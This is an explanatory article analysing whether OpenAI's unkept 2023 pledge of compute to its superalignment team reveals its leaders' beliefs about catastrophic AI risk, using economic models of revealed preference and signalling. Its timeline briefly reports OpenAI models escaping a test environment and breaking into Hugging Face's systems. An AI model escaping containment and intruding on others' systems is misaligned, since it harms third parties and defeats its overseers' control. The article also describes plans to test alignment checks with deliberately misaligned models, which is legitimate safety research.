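# What AI companies' safety spending and staff departures show about their leaders' beliefs on risk

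## OpenAI's safety pledge and the question it raises

Leaders of the largest artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. They also decide how much equipment, money and staff their companies put into preventing one, so outsiders can compare their warnings with their decisions. At OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, the decisions seemed not to match the warnings. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on keeping future AI systems under human control, and it set up a new team to lead the work. In May 2024 it closed the team. People drop safety measures for many reasons, some of them unrelated to how much danger they see, so the closure does not by itself show that OpenAI's leaders had stopped believing their own warnings.

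### OpenAI, compute and the superalignment team

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single AI system as smart as any person, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI restructured to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control. A few directors, most of whom held no equity in the company, could therefore dismiss its chief executive. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought OpenAI a mass market, and by 2026 the company had about 4,500 employees.

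In AI, "compute" means computing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, using a very large amount of data, until its output improves. The chips are expensive and scarce, and time used for safety experiments is unavailable for developing the next product or answering customers. Safety researchers need them because learning how a large model behaves usually requires running it, and often retraining it with something altered.

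The alignment research that OpenAI announced in 2023 needed more compute than most. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like those rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike argued that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that existing methods would fail on such systems. They thought this "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade and might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

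Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human specialist, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Researchers would first look for a way to train such a system on tasks too hard for people to grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. They would check the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. All of this requires compute, and the last step uses it on models that could not be sold.

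Sutskever and Leike led the new superalignment team and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. In the same announcement, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over those four years. Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined the new one, Leike said at the time (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). The team had about 25 members left when it closed (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current products and on misuse, bias and disinformation, so a cut to this team would not by itself show a cut to the company's safety work as a whole.

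### The people and the November 2023 board crisis

Altman had been chief executive since 2019. Brockman was OpenAI's president and chaired its board. Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, was chief scientist and a director, so the team was represented at the top of the company. Leike was head of alignment. Mira Murati was chief technology officer and Bob McGrew was vice president of research. According to Kahn, both helped decide whether to grant the team's requests for extra compute. "OpenAI's leaders" here means these six people, who may not have agreed with one another.

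On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. Besides Sutskever, the remaining directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board's stated reason, in a public notice (OpenAI, 2023), was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The notice did not mention a dispute over safety, although colleagues' worries about his handling of safety had contributed to the decision. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Of about 770 employees, 745 then signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the removal. By 22 November OpenAI had reinstated Altman (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI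 CEO*). The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Murati returned to her old post and Sutskever lost his board seat, according to the messages to staff from Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Kahn reported that Sutskever never resumed work at the company, though he did not formally leave until the following May.

### Timeline, July 2023 to October 2026

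- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the superalignment team and the compute pledge.
- 17 November 2023: The board removes Altman.
- 22 November 2023: Altman returns.
- 17 May 2024: Leike gives his reasons for resigning, days after Sutskever announced his own departure, and news breaks that OpenAI has closed their team, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.
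- 21 May 2024: Kahn reports that the team never received the compute that OpenAI had promised.
- September 2024: Murati leaves, and Altman announces a new "mission alignment" team.
- Early 2026: OpenAI disbands that team and moves its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.
- 18 May 2026: A federal jury rejects Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from its nonprofit mission.
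- July 2026: OpenAI's models escape a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by the company's own account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- July 2026: OpenAI breaks up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, according to a Financial Times report that the company disputes; Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers both versions.
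- 18 August 2026: OpenAI says that it paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.
- 9 October 2026: OpenAI confirms that it has fired three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give research on superintelligence 20% of the compute the company had secured by that July. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company put the extra compute used by its new safety monitoring at about 20%. The two figures measure different things, so the second is not evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge late.

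### Five explanations for the same conduct

What does this conduct show about how likely OpenAI's leaders think AI is to cause a catastrophe? That estimate is their risk belief, which is separate from how much they care about the risk. Two neighbours can agree that the river will flood about once in fifty years, yet only one of them may worry about it.

Suppose a couple in one of those houses told their mortgage lender they would keep the house insured against floods, and a year later the lender finds that the policy has lapsed. At least five things could explain the lapse, and each has a counterpart at OpenAI.

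- A changed risk belief means that the leaders have come to think a catastrophe less likely than they once did. The couple have seen a new survey of the river and no longer expect it to reach the house.
- Changed priorities leave the risk belief where it was, while other aims come to weigh more. The couple fear the river as much as ever, but a child has started university and the premium now goes on fees.
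- Mismanagement means that the company failed to carry out what its leaders wanted, through disorder, vague plans or internal conflict. Each of the couple thought the other had renewed the policy.
- A changed view of method means that the leaders still fear the risk but think a different kind of safety work reduces it better. The couple cancelled the policy and spent the money on a flood wall.
- A promise never meant as a budget is a statement of good intentions that nobody planned to turn into a fixed amount. The couple wanted to reassure the lender and had never asked what a policy would cost.

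The lender knows only that the policy has lapsed, which fits all five stories. This is an identification problem, because several combinations of belief, values and competence would produce the same conduct, and the lender cannot identify the right one from the conduct alone. A further fact may help if it is likely under one story but not under another. The lender would learn a good deal from a builder's invoice for a wall, but very little from observing an unpaid premium a second time.

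Several of the explanations have some initial support in OpenAI's case. Leike complained that the company had come to favor products over safety, which suggests that its priorities had changed. According to Kahn's sources, the board crisis led the superalignment team to lose the one member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. That looks more like internal conflict, which falls under mismanagement. Altman and Brockman, in their reply to Leike, stressed rigorous testing and empirical understanding, as people might if their view of the right method had changed.

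More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A leader who comes to think a catastrophe is less likely will probably also give other aims more weight, and one executive may have changed their mind while another merely lost track of a budget. Leaders who never meant the promise as a budget could hold any belief about the risk, even that it is very high, since people do make vague promises about things that frighten them.

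### Why the answer matters for the next promise

The lender's next step depends on which explanation is true. If the couple forgot, an automatic payment solves the problem, and the lender can otherwise trust their word. If the money went to university fees instead, a reminder won't help, and the lender needs a penalty or a way to collect the premium directly. If they trust the new survey, the lender has to argue with them about the river. If they built a wall, the lender should send someone to inspect it and perhaps stop asking about the policy. If they never had a sum in mind, the lender should get one in writing.

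People who rely on an AI company's promises face the same choice with more at stake. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI was also recruiting, and it urged machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. Anyone who took a job because of the pledge was betting that OpenAI would keep it. Legislators make a similar bet when they accept a voluntary commitment instead of imposing a rule. Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central fight as whether either Musk or Altman could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle that question.

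OpenAI has continued to make promises. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring. If the trouble in 2023 was disorder or loose wording, outside assessors are a good remedy, since they can notice when the company fails to do what it announced. They are a weaker remedy for changed priorities, at least if the company can still narrow their access or end the arrangement.

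Two weeks later, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a starting point for safety standards that AI companies would share, and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit doesn't restrict a company until it has a model that would exceed it. If competition made safety work a lower priority after 2023, standards that also bind OpenAI's rivals would ease the pressure, and the proposal deserves some credit for addressing the right cause. But the leaders would have much less reason to keep to the limit once it began to hold them back if they now think a catastrophe is unlikely.

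## What spending and staffing can show about a belief

The lender in the flood story can judge what the couple think only from what they do. Economists have long worked on this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people want from what they buy, an approach economists call revealed preference. An observer records one shopper's purchases at different prices and incomes. If the shopper buys coffee when tea would have cost no more, she presumably prefers coffee. Enough such purchases limit what she can buy next without contradicting her earlier choices.

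A leader dividing up compute doesn't know whether a catastrophe is coming, so the decision depends on a belief as well as a preference. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of such choices, in which an action leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, such as "the river floods" or "the river stays in its banks". He showed that if a person's ranking of actions obeys certain rules of consistency, the person chooses as if multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding up the results. An observer who sees enough choices can then work backwards to those probabilities, which are the person's revealed beliefs.

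### Why one choice fits several beliefs

Suppose the couple will pay at most $20 for a contract that pays $1,000 if the river floods. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not it floods, they seem to put the chance of a flood at 2%. But after a flood they would have a ruined kitchen to replace, and a dollar might be worth twice as much to them as it is now. In that case, paying $20 would mean they put the chance at roughly 1%. Offering them more contracts would not show which is right, because they would make the same choices if they thought the odds of a flood were half as high and valued money after one twice as much.

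Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Savage's method of inferring probabilities from a person's choices yields a single set only if the observer assumes in advance that utility is not state-dependent. That is a strong assumption for an AI catastrophe, because money and compute might be worth nothing afterwards.

Savage also treated the states as outside the person's control. A leader who pays for safety research is trying to change the odds of the event in question, a situation decision theorists call moral hazard. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argued that the framework can still describe such choices. But the observer must then also estimate how far the leader thinks the research would shift the odds.

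The economist Charles Manski illustrated the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) imagined six types of proposer. Three want as much as possible for themselves, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ only in how likely they think the other player is to accept a given offer. With $100 to divide, the selfish three would offer $25, $50 and $50, and the fair-minded three would offer $50, $50 and $67. Four of the six therefore offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish people who expect the other player to refuse a much lower offer.

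Manski found the same problem in research on education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college will earn them, but a researcher assumes they consider it, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Outsiders can misread AI leaders this way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and assumes that OpenAI's leaders agree, will infer from a small safety budget that they don't care about it. An observer who instead assumes that the leaders care about catastrophe as much as anyone would will infer from the same budget that they think it unlikely.

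### When the chooser may be making mistakes

All of this assumes that people do what they judge best. Organisations often don't, and allowing for their failures makes the identification problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether a machine could learn a person's goals from the person's behaviour. They explained behaviour as the product of a "reward function", which scores every action in every situation according to what the person wants, and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

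Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. The result holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more behaviour would not help identify the reward function.

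In this scheme, mismanagement at OpenAI is a case of good goals and a bad planner. The superalignment team would have received little compute from a well-run company whose leaders wanted it to have little, or from a disorderly one whose leaders wanted it to have the full 20%. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point about revealed preference that missing a goal one could have reached doesn't show that one wanted to miss it.

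Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts, are about as simple as possible. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of nearly equal length in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably does the worst thing for getting it.

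The argument may prove too much. Physicists also have to divide what they observe into laws of nature and starting conditions, and one could construct equally silly divisions there, yet few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple laws. The paper's practical conclusion still holds despite this objection. People judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. The paper calls these normative assumptions and argues that observing behaviour alone cannot supply them.

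An outsider might reasonably assume that OpenAI would not overlook a fifth of its GPUs, its scarcest resource, for ten months, since engineers compete for them daily. Finding out how OpenAI handled the team's requests would test this assumption about how companies work, because executives made a choice only if the requests reached them and they turned them down.

### A model of the safety share

A small model shows how much each explanation has to account for. Let s be the share of compute that goes to safety, which leaves 1−s for everything else. Suppose that a leader picks s to make this quantity as large as possible:

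b·ln(1−s) + k·ln(s)

Here b is the value the leader puts on the other uses of compute, k is the value of safety work, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: going from 1% to 2% on safety is worth as much as going from 10% to 20%. The value of safety work is itself a product,

k = w·p·q

where w is the weight the leader gives to a catastrophe, p is the probability the leader assigns to it (the risk belief), and q is how well the leader thinks safety work reduces it.

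At the best share, one more sliver of compute would do as much good in safety as in its present use. The gain from adding to safety is k/s per unit and the loss elsewhere is b/(1−s). Setting these equal gives

s = k/(b+k), or equivalently k/b = s/(1−s)

A leader who chooses 20% must therefore have a k/b of 0.25. A leader who chooses 2%, the top of the range that the superalignment team was later reported to have received, must have a k/b of about 0.0204, which is lower by a factor of 12.25.

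To put numbers on the causes, start with b = 1, w = 5, p = 10% and q = 0.5, which gives a safety share of 20%. Each of these changes takes it to 2%:

| What changes | From | To | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, p | 10% | 0.8% | Changed risk belief |
| Value of other uses, b | 1 | 12.25 | Changed priorities |
| Weight on catastrophe, w | 5 | 0.41 | Changed priorities |
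| Effectiveness of safety work, q | 0.5 | 0.041 | Changed view of method |
| Both p and b | 10% and 1 | 2.9% and 3.5 | A mixture |

An observer who sees only s can work out the ratio k/b, but not k or b separately, however precise the figure for s. The last row is perhaps the most realistic. A leader who became somewhat less worried while the company's products became a good deal more valuable would make the whole cut without a dramatic change in either.

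The size of the implied change also depends on the logarithm, which was chosen for convenience. If returns diminish more slowly, so that the leader maximises b·√(1−s) + k·√s instead, the best share satisfies s/(1−s) = (k/b)². The same fall from 20% to 2% then requires k/b to drop only 3.5-fold, which could result from the leader revising p from 10% to 2.9%. So even someone who knew that b, w and q had not changed could not tell how far the risk belief had moved without also knowing how quickly the returns to compute diminish.

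Real companies also have commitments. Suppose that a fraction m of the compute must go to paying customers whatever the leader thinks, and that only the rest is open to choice. The best share becomes (1−m)·k/(b+k). With the original numbers and m = 90%, it is 2%, and the leader's beliefs and values are exactly what they were at 20%. (OpenAI's pledge covered compute it had already secured, which should have been easier to set aside, though chips in hand can also have a queue of claimants.)

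Safety work can also make money. Training a model on people's ratings makes it both safer and a better product, so a leader who thought catastrophe impossible would still fund some safety work. To account for this, k would need a commercial term, and a generous safety budget would then be weaker evidence of fear than it looks. Competition affects q. A leader who expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway may think that safety research at their own company does little good, and so spend little on it while remaining very frightened.

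The model does not cover two of the five explanations. One is mismanagement, where either nobody was maximising anything, or somebody was and the organisation failed to carry out the decision. The other is that the compute pledge was a promise never meant as a budget. In that case, 20% was never anyone's preferred share, so the preferred share did not fall from 20% to 2%.

### Where the compute comes from

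Combining everything except safety into one term, b, hides a choice that AI companies constantly face about where to get more compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the other uses in an economic model. The model's AI company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The company can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get worse service, or from capability research, which then takes longer to finish.

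Gan asks what a regulator should do. The company in the model has no aims of its own, so the model doesn't describe how Altman or anyone else decides. The regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, subject to limits on delay and on how much service customers lose. In the baseline, the compute for safety should come from customers alone if they will end up with more than 63.5% of all compute once capability research is finished. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

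The threshold stays at 63.5% whether the probability of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%. A higher probability makes extra safety compute more valuable, but in the same proportion for both sources. So taking compute from researchers rather than customers doesn't show that a company is more afraid. In Gan's model, fear doesn't affect how much the company can sacrifice either, because the regulator's limit on lost service fixes that amount. In the simpler model above, though, a leader's fear sets the size of the sacrifice. An outsider would do better to look at how much a company gave up than at whether its researchers or customers lost the compute.

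A small share of compute for safety can also be consistent with serious worry about risk. In Gan's baseline, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If even more of the learning needs no compute, extra chips add very little, while slowing capability research gives all the learning more time. A worried leader who saw the problem this way would let the safety share stay small and delay the next model, so anyone looking only at the share would miss the evidence of that worry.

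Gan also collects estimates of how OpenAI divides its spending, which show that the value of other uses can change quickly. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the ratio of everything else to research and development rose from one third to one. In the logarithmic model, that means the relative value of everything else tripled in a year. The estimates are in dollars, include some safety work under research, and cover a later period than the pledge. A threefold rise is also well short of twelvefold, but it is large enough to make changed priorities a plausible explanation for part of a cut.

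### Talk and costly signals

If choices can't separate beliefs from values, Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect. Economists had long refused to trust what people said about their expectations, but Manski found little scientific basis for this. When surveys ask for a percentage chance, people give one about as willingly as they answer vaguer questions, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100. The economist Thomas Juster had already found in 1966 that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than a yes or no about whether they intended to buy it. People also interpret phrases like "very likely" differently, a problem that numbers avoid.

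A person answering a survey about next year's income gains nothing by distorting the answer, but the head of an AI company may gain a good deal by distorting an estimate of AI risk. A frightening estimate can attract recruits who want to work on the danger, and it advertises the power of the product. A reassuring one may keep regulators away.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the speaker and the listener want different things, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The range can be narrower when their interests are closer.

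Suppose, for example, that the true risk could be anything from 0 to 100, all values equally likely, and that a leader always wants the public to act on a figure 10 points below the truth. If the public knows this, an exact number from the leader is uninformative, because the leader would understate the risk and the public would correct for that. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the most the leader can convey is whether the risk is above or below 70. The public then acts on the middle of the range it is given, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A leader who knows that the risk is exactly 70 wants the public to act on 60, which is midway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. The leader prefers to say "above" when the risk is higher than 70 and "below" when it is lower, so the message is truthful. If the leader wanted the public to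 act on a figure 25 or more points below the truth, no message would carry any information.

Leaders' warnings about AI tend to be imprecise about how likely the harm is. OpenAI's 2023 statement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction is consistent with a 2% or a 40% chance, which would justify very different budgets.

An observer can learn more from an action when it is costly, provided it costs some people more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. Less able workers produce 1 unit for an employer and able workers produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs less able workers y and able workers, who find it easier, only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who gets the education is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than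 the wage of 1 available without it. An able worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only able workers get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of ability. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If education cost both groups only y/2, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing.

Safety spending can work as a costly signal in the same way, although a GPU costs the same whoever buys it. A leader who expects a catastrophe gets a lower chance of it for the money, while one who doesn't gets only the good publicity. However, the spending signals the whole product w·p·q, so a leader may believe the risk is high and still hold back because the available research looks useless. Similarly, with Spence's numbers, if the employer demanded 2.5 units of education, even able workers would do better not to get it, and the employer could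 infer nothing about their ability from their lack of it.

Pledging compute and delivering it are therefore very different evidence. Announcing the pledge in July 2023 immediately brought OpenAI recruits and goodwill, and would have done so whatever its leaders believed. Providing the chips month after month would have meant giving up products. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two co-authors classified signals of this kind in October 2023 for CSET, her research centre at Georgetown. Their categories include "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that is damaging to break, "sunk costs", which are incurred at the start, and "installment costs", which are incurred over time. The pledge was an attempt at tying hands, while delivering the compute would have been an installment cost.

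OpenAI gave outsiders no way to see how much compute the team received, so backing out of the pledge would hurt the company only if an insider talked. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which deals with companies that want to show good intentions, uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. The pledge was easy to fake in this sense, so in 2023 it should have only slightly changed an observer's estimate of the leaders' beliefs about risk. OpenAI's abandonment of the pledge therefore can't count as a large reversal of strong evidence.

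### Chief executives and their stock options

Researchers can infer an executive's beliefs from conduct with some rigour, as Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate did for chief executives of large American companies in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004). A stock option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Companies pay chief executives partly in options that they can't sell, so their wealth, like their careers, depends heavily on one company. Cautious executives should therefore use their options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate reasoned that those who kept failing to do so believed their own leadership would push the price higher.

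The study covered 477 companies from 1980 to 1994 and used three measures of executive overconfidence. The first counted executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options into the fifth year even though the shares had risen 67% above the exercise price. The second counted those who kept an option until its final year, and the third those who bought more of their company's stock than they sold in most of their early years. The measures differed considerably, with the first classing 58 of 113 eligible executives as overconfident and the second 85 of 661. But as the researchers had predicted, overconfident executives invested more when their firms had cash available and cut back when they would have had to issue new shares, presumably because they thought the market was underpricing those shares.

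Malmendier and Tate then considered other reasons the executives might have held their options, and argued against each. Executives with good inside information should have profited by waiting, and should have held on in some years and sold in others as the news changed. These executives beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only about 46% of the time, and the same people held on repeatedly. Greater tolerance for risk should have made them more willing to borrow, which would have made their investment depend less on cash. Neither risk tolerance nor a wish to postpone tax would explain why they bought more stock. Procrastination doesn't explain the delay either, since more than 68% of those who kept an option to its last year had made other transactions in their own portfolios in the preceding two years. Finally, if holding on had successfully signalled to investors that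 the company was sound, new shares should have been easier to sell at a fair price, which would also have made investment less dependent on cash.

Bayat, however, rejects repeated holding as a measure of overconfidence. *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence* followed executives from one company to another and found that conditions in the firm and the market strongly influenced when they exercised their options. Economists still disagree about what these choices reveal, even with hundreds of executives, years of repeated choices and a dollar value on each.

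Malmendier and Tate's method is still worth copying. For each rival explanation, they worked out what else should be true if it were correct and checked it, rather than relying on the first behaviour that fitted their own. The same checks would be much weaker for OpenAI, because there is only one company with six leaders, and nobody can later test a belief about catastrophe against the index.

Personal finances would also be less helpful for judging beliefs about extinction. Someone who thinks the company's shares will double has an obvious reason to keep them, but someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has no similar investment to make, because no asset would pay out if that happened. The chance of extinction lowers the expected value of every holding equally, so two executives who put it at 1% and 10% could sensibly own the same portfolio. At most, the more worried one might save less.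 State-dependent utility made the flood contract harder to interpret, but here it removes nearly all the information about beliefs.

### A company's decision and one leader's belief

Malmendier and Tate could compare how executives used their own money with how their companies used company money. OpenAI's division of compute shows only what the company did, and a company's decision may not match what anyone there believes.

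The share of compute a company gives to safety can fall without any leader's beliefs or priorities changing. Suppose one camp of leaders would give safety 39% and another would give it 1%. If they have equal say and split the difference, safety gets 20%. If the first camp then loses an argument over something else and its say shrinks to one-fortieth of the total, safety's share drops to about 2%. Sutskever was in much the same position as the first camp after he lost his influence at OpenAI in the board crisis.

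Delegation also makes it harder to infer a leader's beliefs from spending. Altman spoke for the company in public, while, by Kahn's account, Murati and McGrew helped decide on the team's requests for more compute. A refusal might have reflected Altman's wishes, Murati's reading of them, or competing demand for compute that week. To link the refusal to one person's belief about risk, an observer would need to know who made the decision, what that person knew about the pledge, and what else the chips could have been used for that day.

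## Checking a compute pledge against what was delivered

OpenAI's critics say it promised the superalignment team a fifth of its compute and delivered a tenth of that or less. OpenAI says the promise was never to one team and that the company is still keeping it. The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI promised in July 2023, and much less about what the team got. To check a promise of resources, an outsider needs to know its exact wording, what total the percentage applies to, how long the promise runs, who should receive the resources, and who can see whether they arrived. OpenAI's pledge left some doubt about nearly all of these.

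### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement, in slightly different terms. In the opening lines, it introduced the new team and dedicated a fifth of its secured compute "to this effort". In a later paragraph, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment in general.

"Secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. AIwire quotes Leike as writing at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which also leaves out the limit.

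"Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could mean only chips already running or include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. At a fast-growing AI company, including contracted capacity can make the total much larger. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue for 2025 was $20 billion. Much of what that money will pay for presumably doesn't exist yet. The 2023 announcement didn't give the total secured compute in any unit, so nobody outside OpenAI could convert the 20% into an amount.

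It is also unclear how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect "20% each year for four years", 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

The pledge's opening lines suggest that the compute was for the team, while the later paragraph suggests it was for the problem. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike seems to have noticed the distinction. In episode *24* (2023) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he was interviewed three weeks after the launch and said that the compute was going "to this effort", then rephrased that as the effort of alignment.

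### What each reading would cost

The size of the promise depends heavily on the base and period used. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's total compute triples every year. If the July 2023 stock is 1, the yearly totals are 1, 3, 9 and 27, or 40 over the four years. A fifth of the original stock is 0.2 each year, which is 20% of the total in year one and 0.7% (0.2/27) in year four. The table shows the share of OpenAI's compute that each reading would require.

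| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, held for four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

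The most generous reading of the pledge implies forty times as much compute as the least generous ones. Slower growth narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If total compute only doubled each year, a fixed allocation equal to a fifth of the 2023 stock would still fall to 2.5% of the total by year four.

The same percentage of compute can therefore break the promise in one year and roughly keep it in another. A team that expected 20% of the company's compute in the first year and got 2% would have received a tenth of what it was due. By the third year, 2% would be nearly the full amount promised, because the company's total compute would have grown. Anyone who compares a recent safety budget with "the 20% pledge" without allowing for that growth will make OpenAI look much worse than the pledge's wording justifies.

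As a company's compute grows, it can also use a smaller share of it to meet a pledge by waiting. Suppose OpenAI owed the smaller amount, a fifth of one year's use of the 2023 stock. Delivering all of it in year one would take 20% of the company's compute, and delivering all of it in year four would take 0.7%. This gives the company an incentive to wait, and there is also a legitimate research reason to do so, since later models are more like the systems the research is about. But the team had given itself four years to solve the problem, and compute that arrives in the fourth year comes too late for most of the experiments.

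### What the team received

Kahn published the first detailed account in Fortune on 21 May 2024, four days after news broke that OpenAI had closed the team. It relies on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his requests for comment.

These people said that OpenAI allocated its compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, which is GPU capacity beyond their budget. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. McGrew relayed the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions.

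The refusals show that the shortage was not an oversight, since the team's requests reached people with the authority to grant them. But the executives may not have thought they were breaking the pledge. If nobody had settled how to count the 20%, McGrew could have turned down a request in March 2024 believing that the company had three more years to make up the difference.

Despite the shortage, the team released a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the team didn't have the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

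In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a New Yorker investigation of Altman, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it had between 1% and 2% "of the company's compute". A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised fifth was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. If it was worth $1 billion, 1% to 2% would be worth $50 million to $100 million, which is a lot of computing for a team of about 25 but much less than its members expected.

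The two reports agree, but they may not be independent, because all the sources for the amounts are anonymous and some of Farrow and Marantz's four could be among Kahn's six. Most of these sources presumably wanted the team to have more compute, but they were also the people best placed to know how much it had. OpenAI's denial in the New Yorker passage concerns the hardware, not the 1% to 2%.

Their figures also use different bases. Kahn's sources measured the team's share against OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute. The New Yorker gave no date for the "company's compute", which most naturally means whatever OpenAI had at the time. Tech Brew's same-day summary of the investigation gave the 1% to 2% figure without a base.

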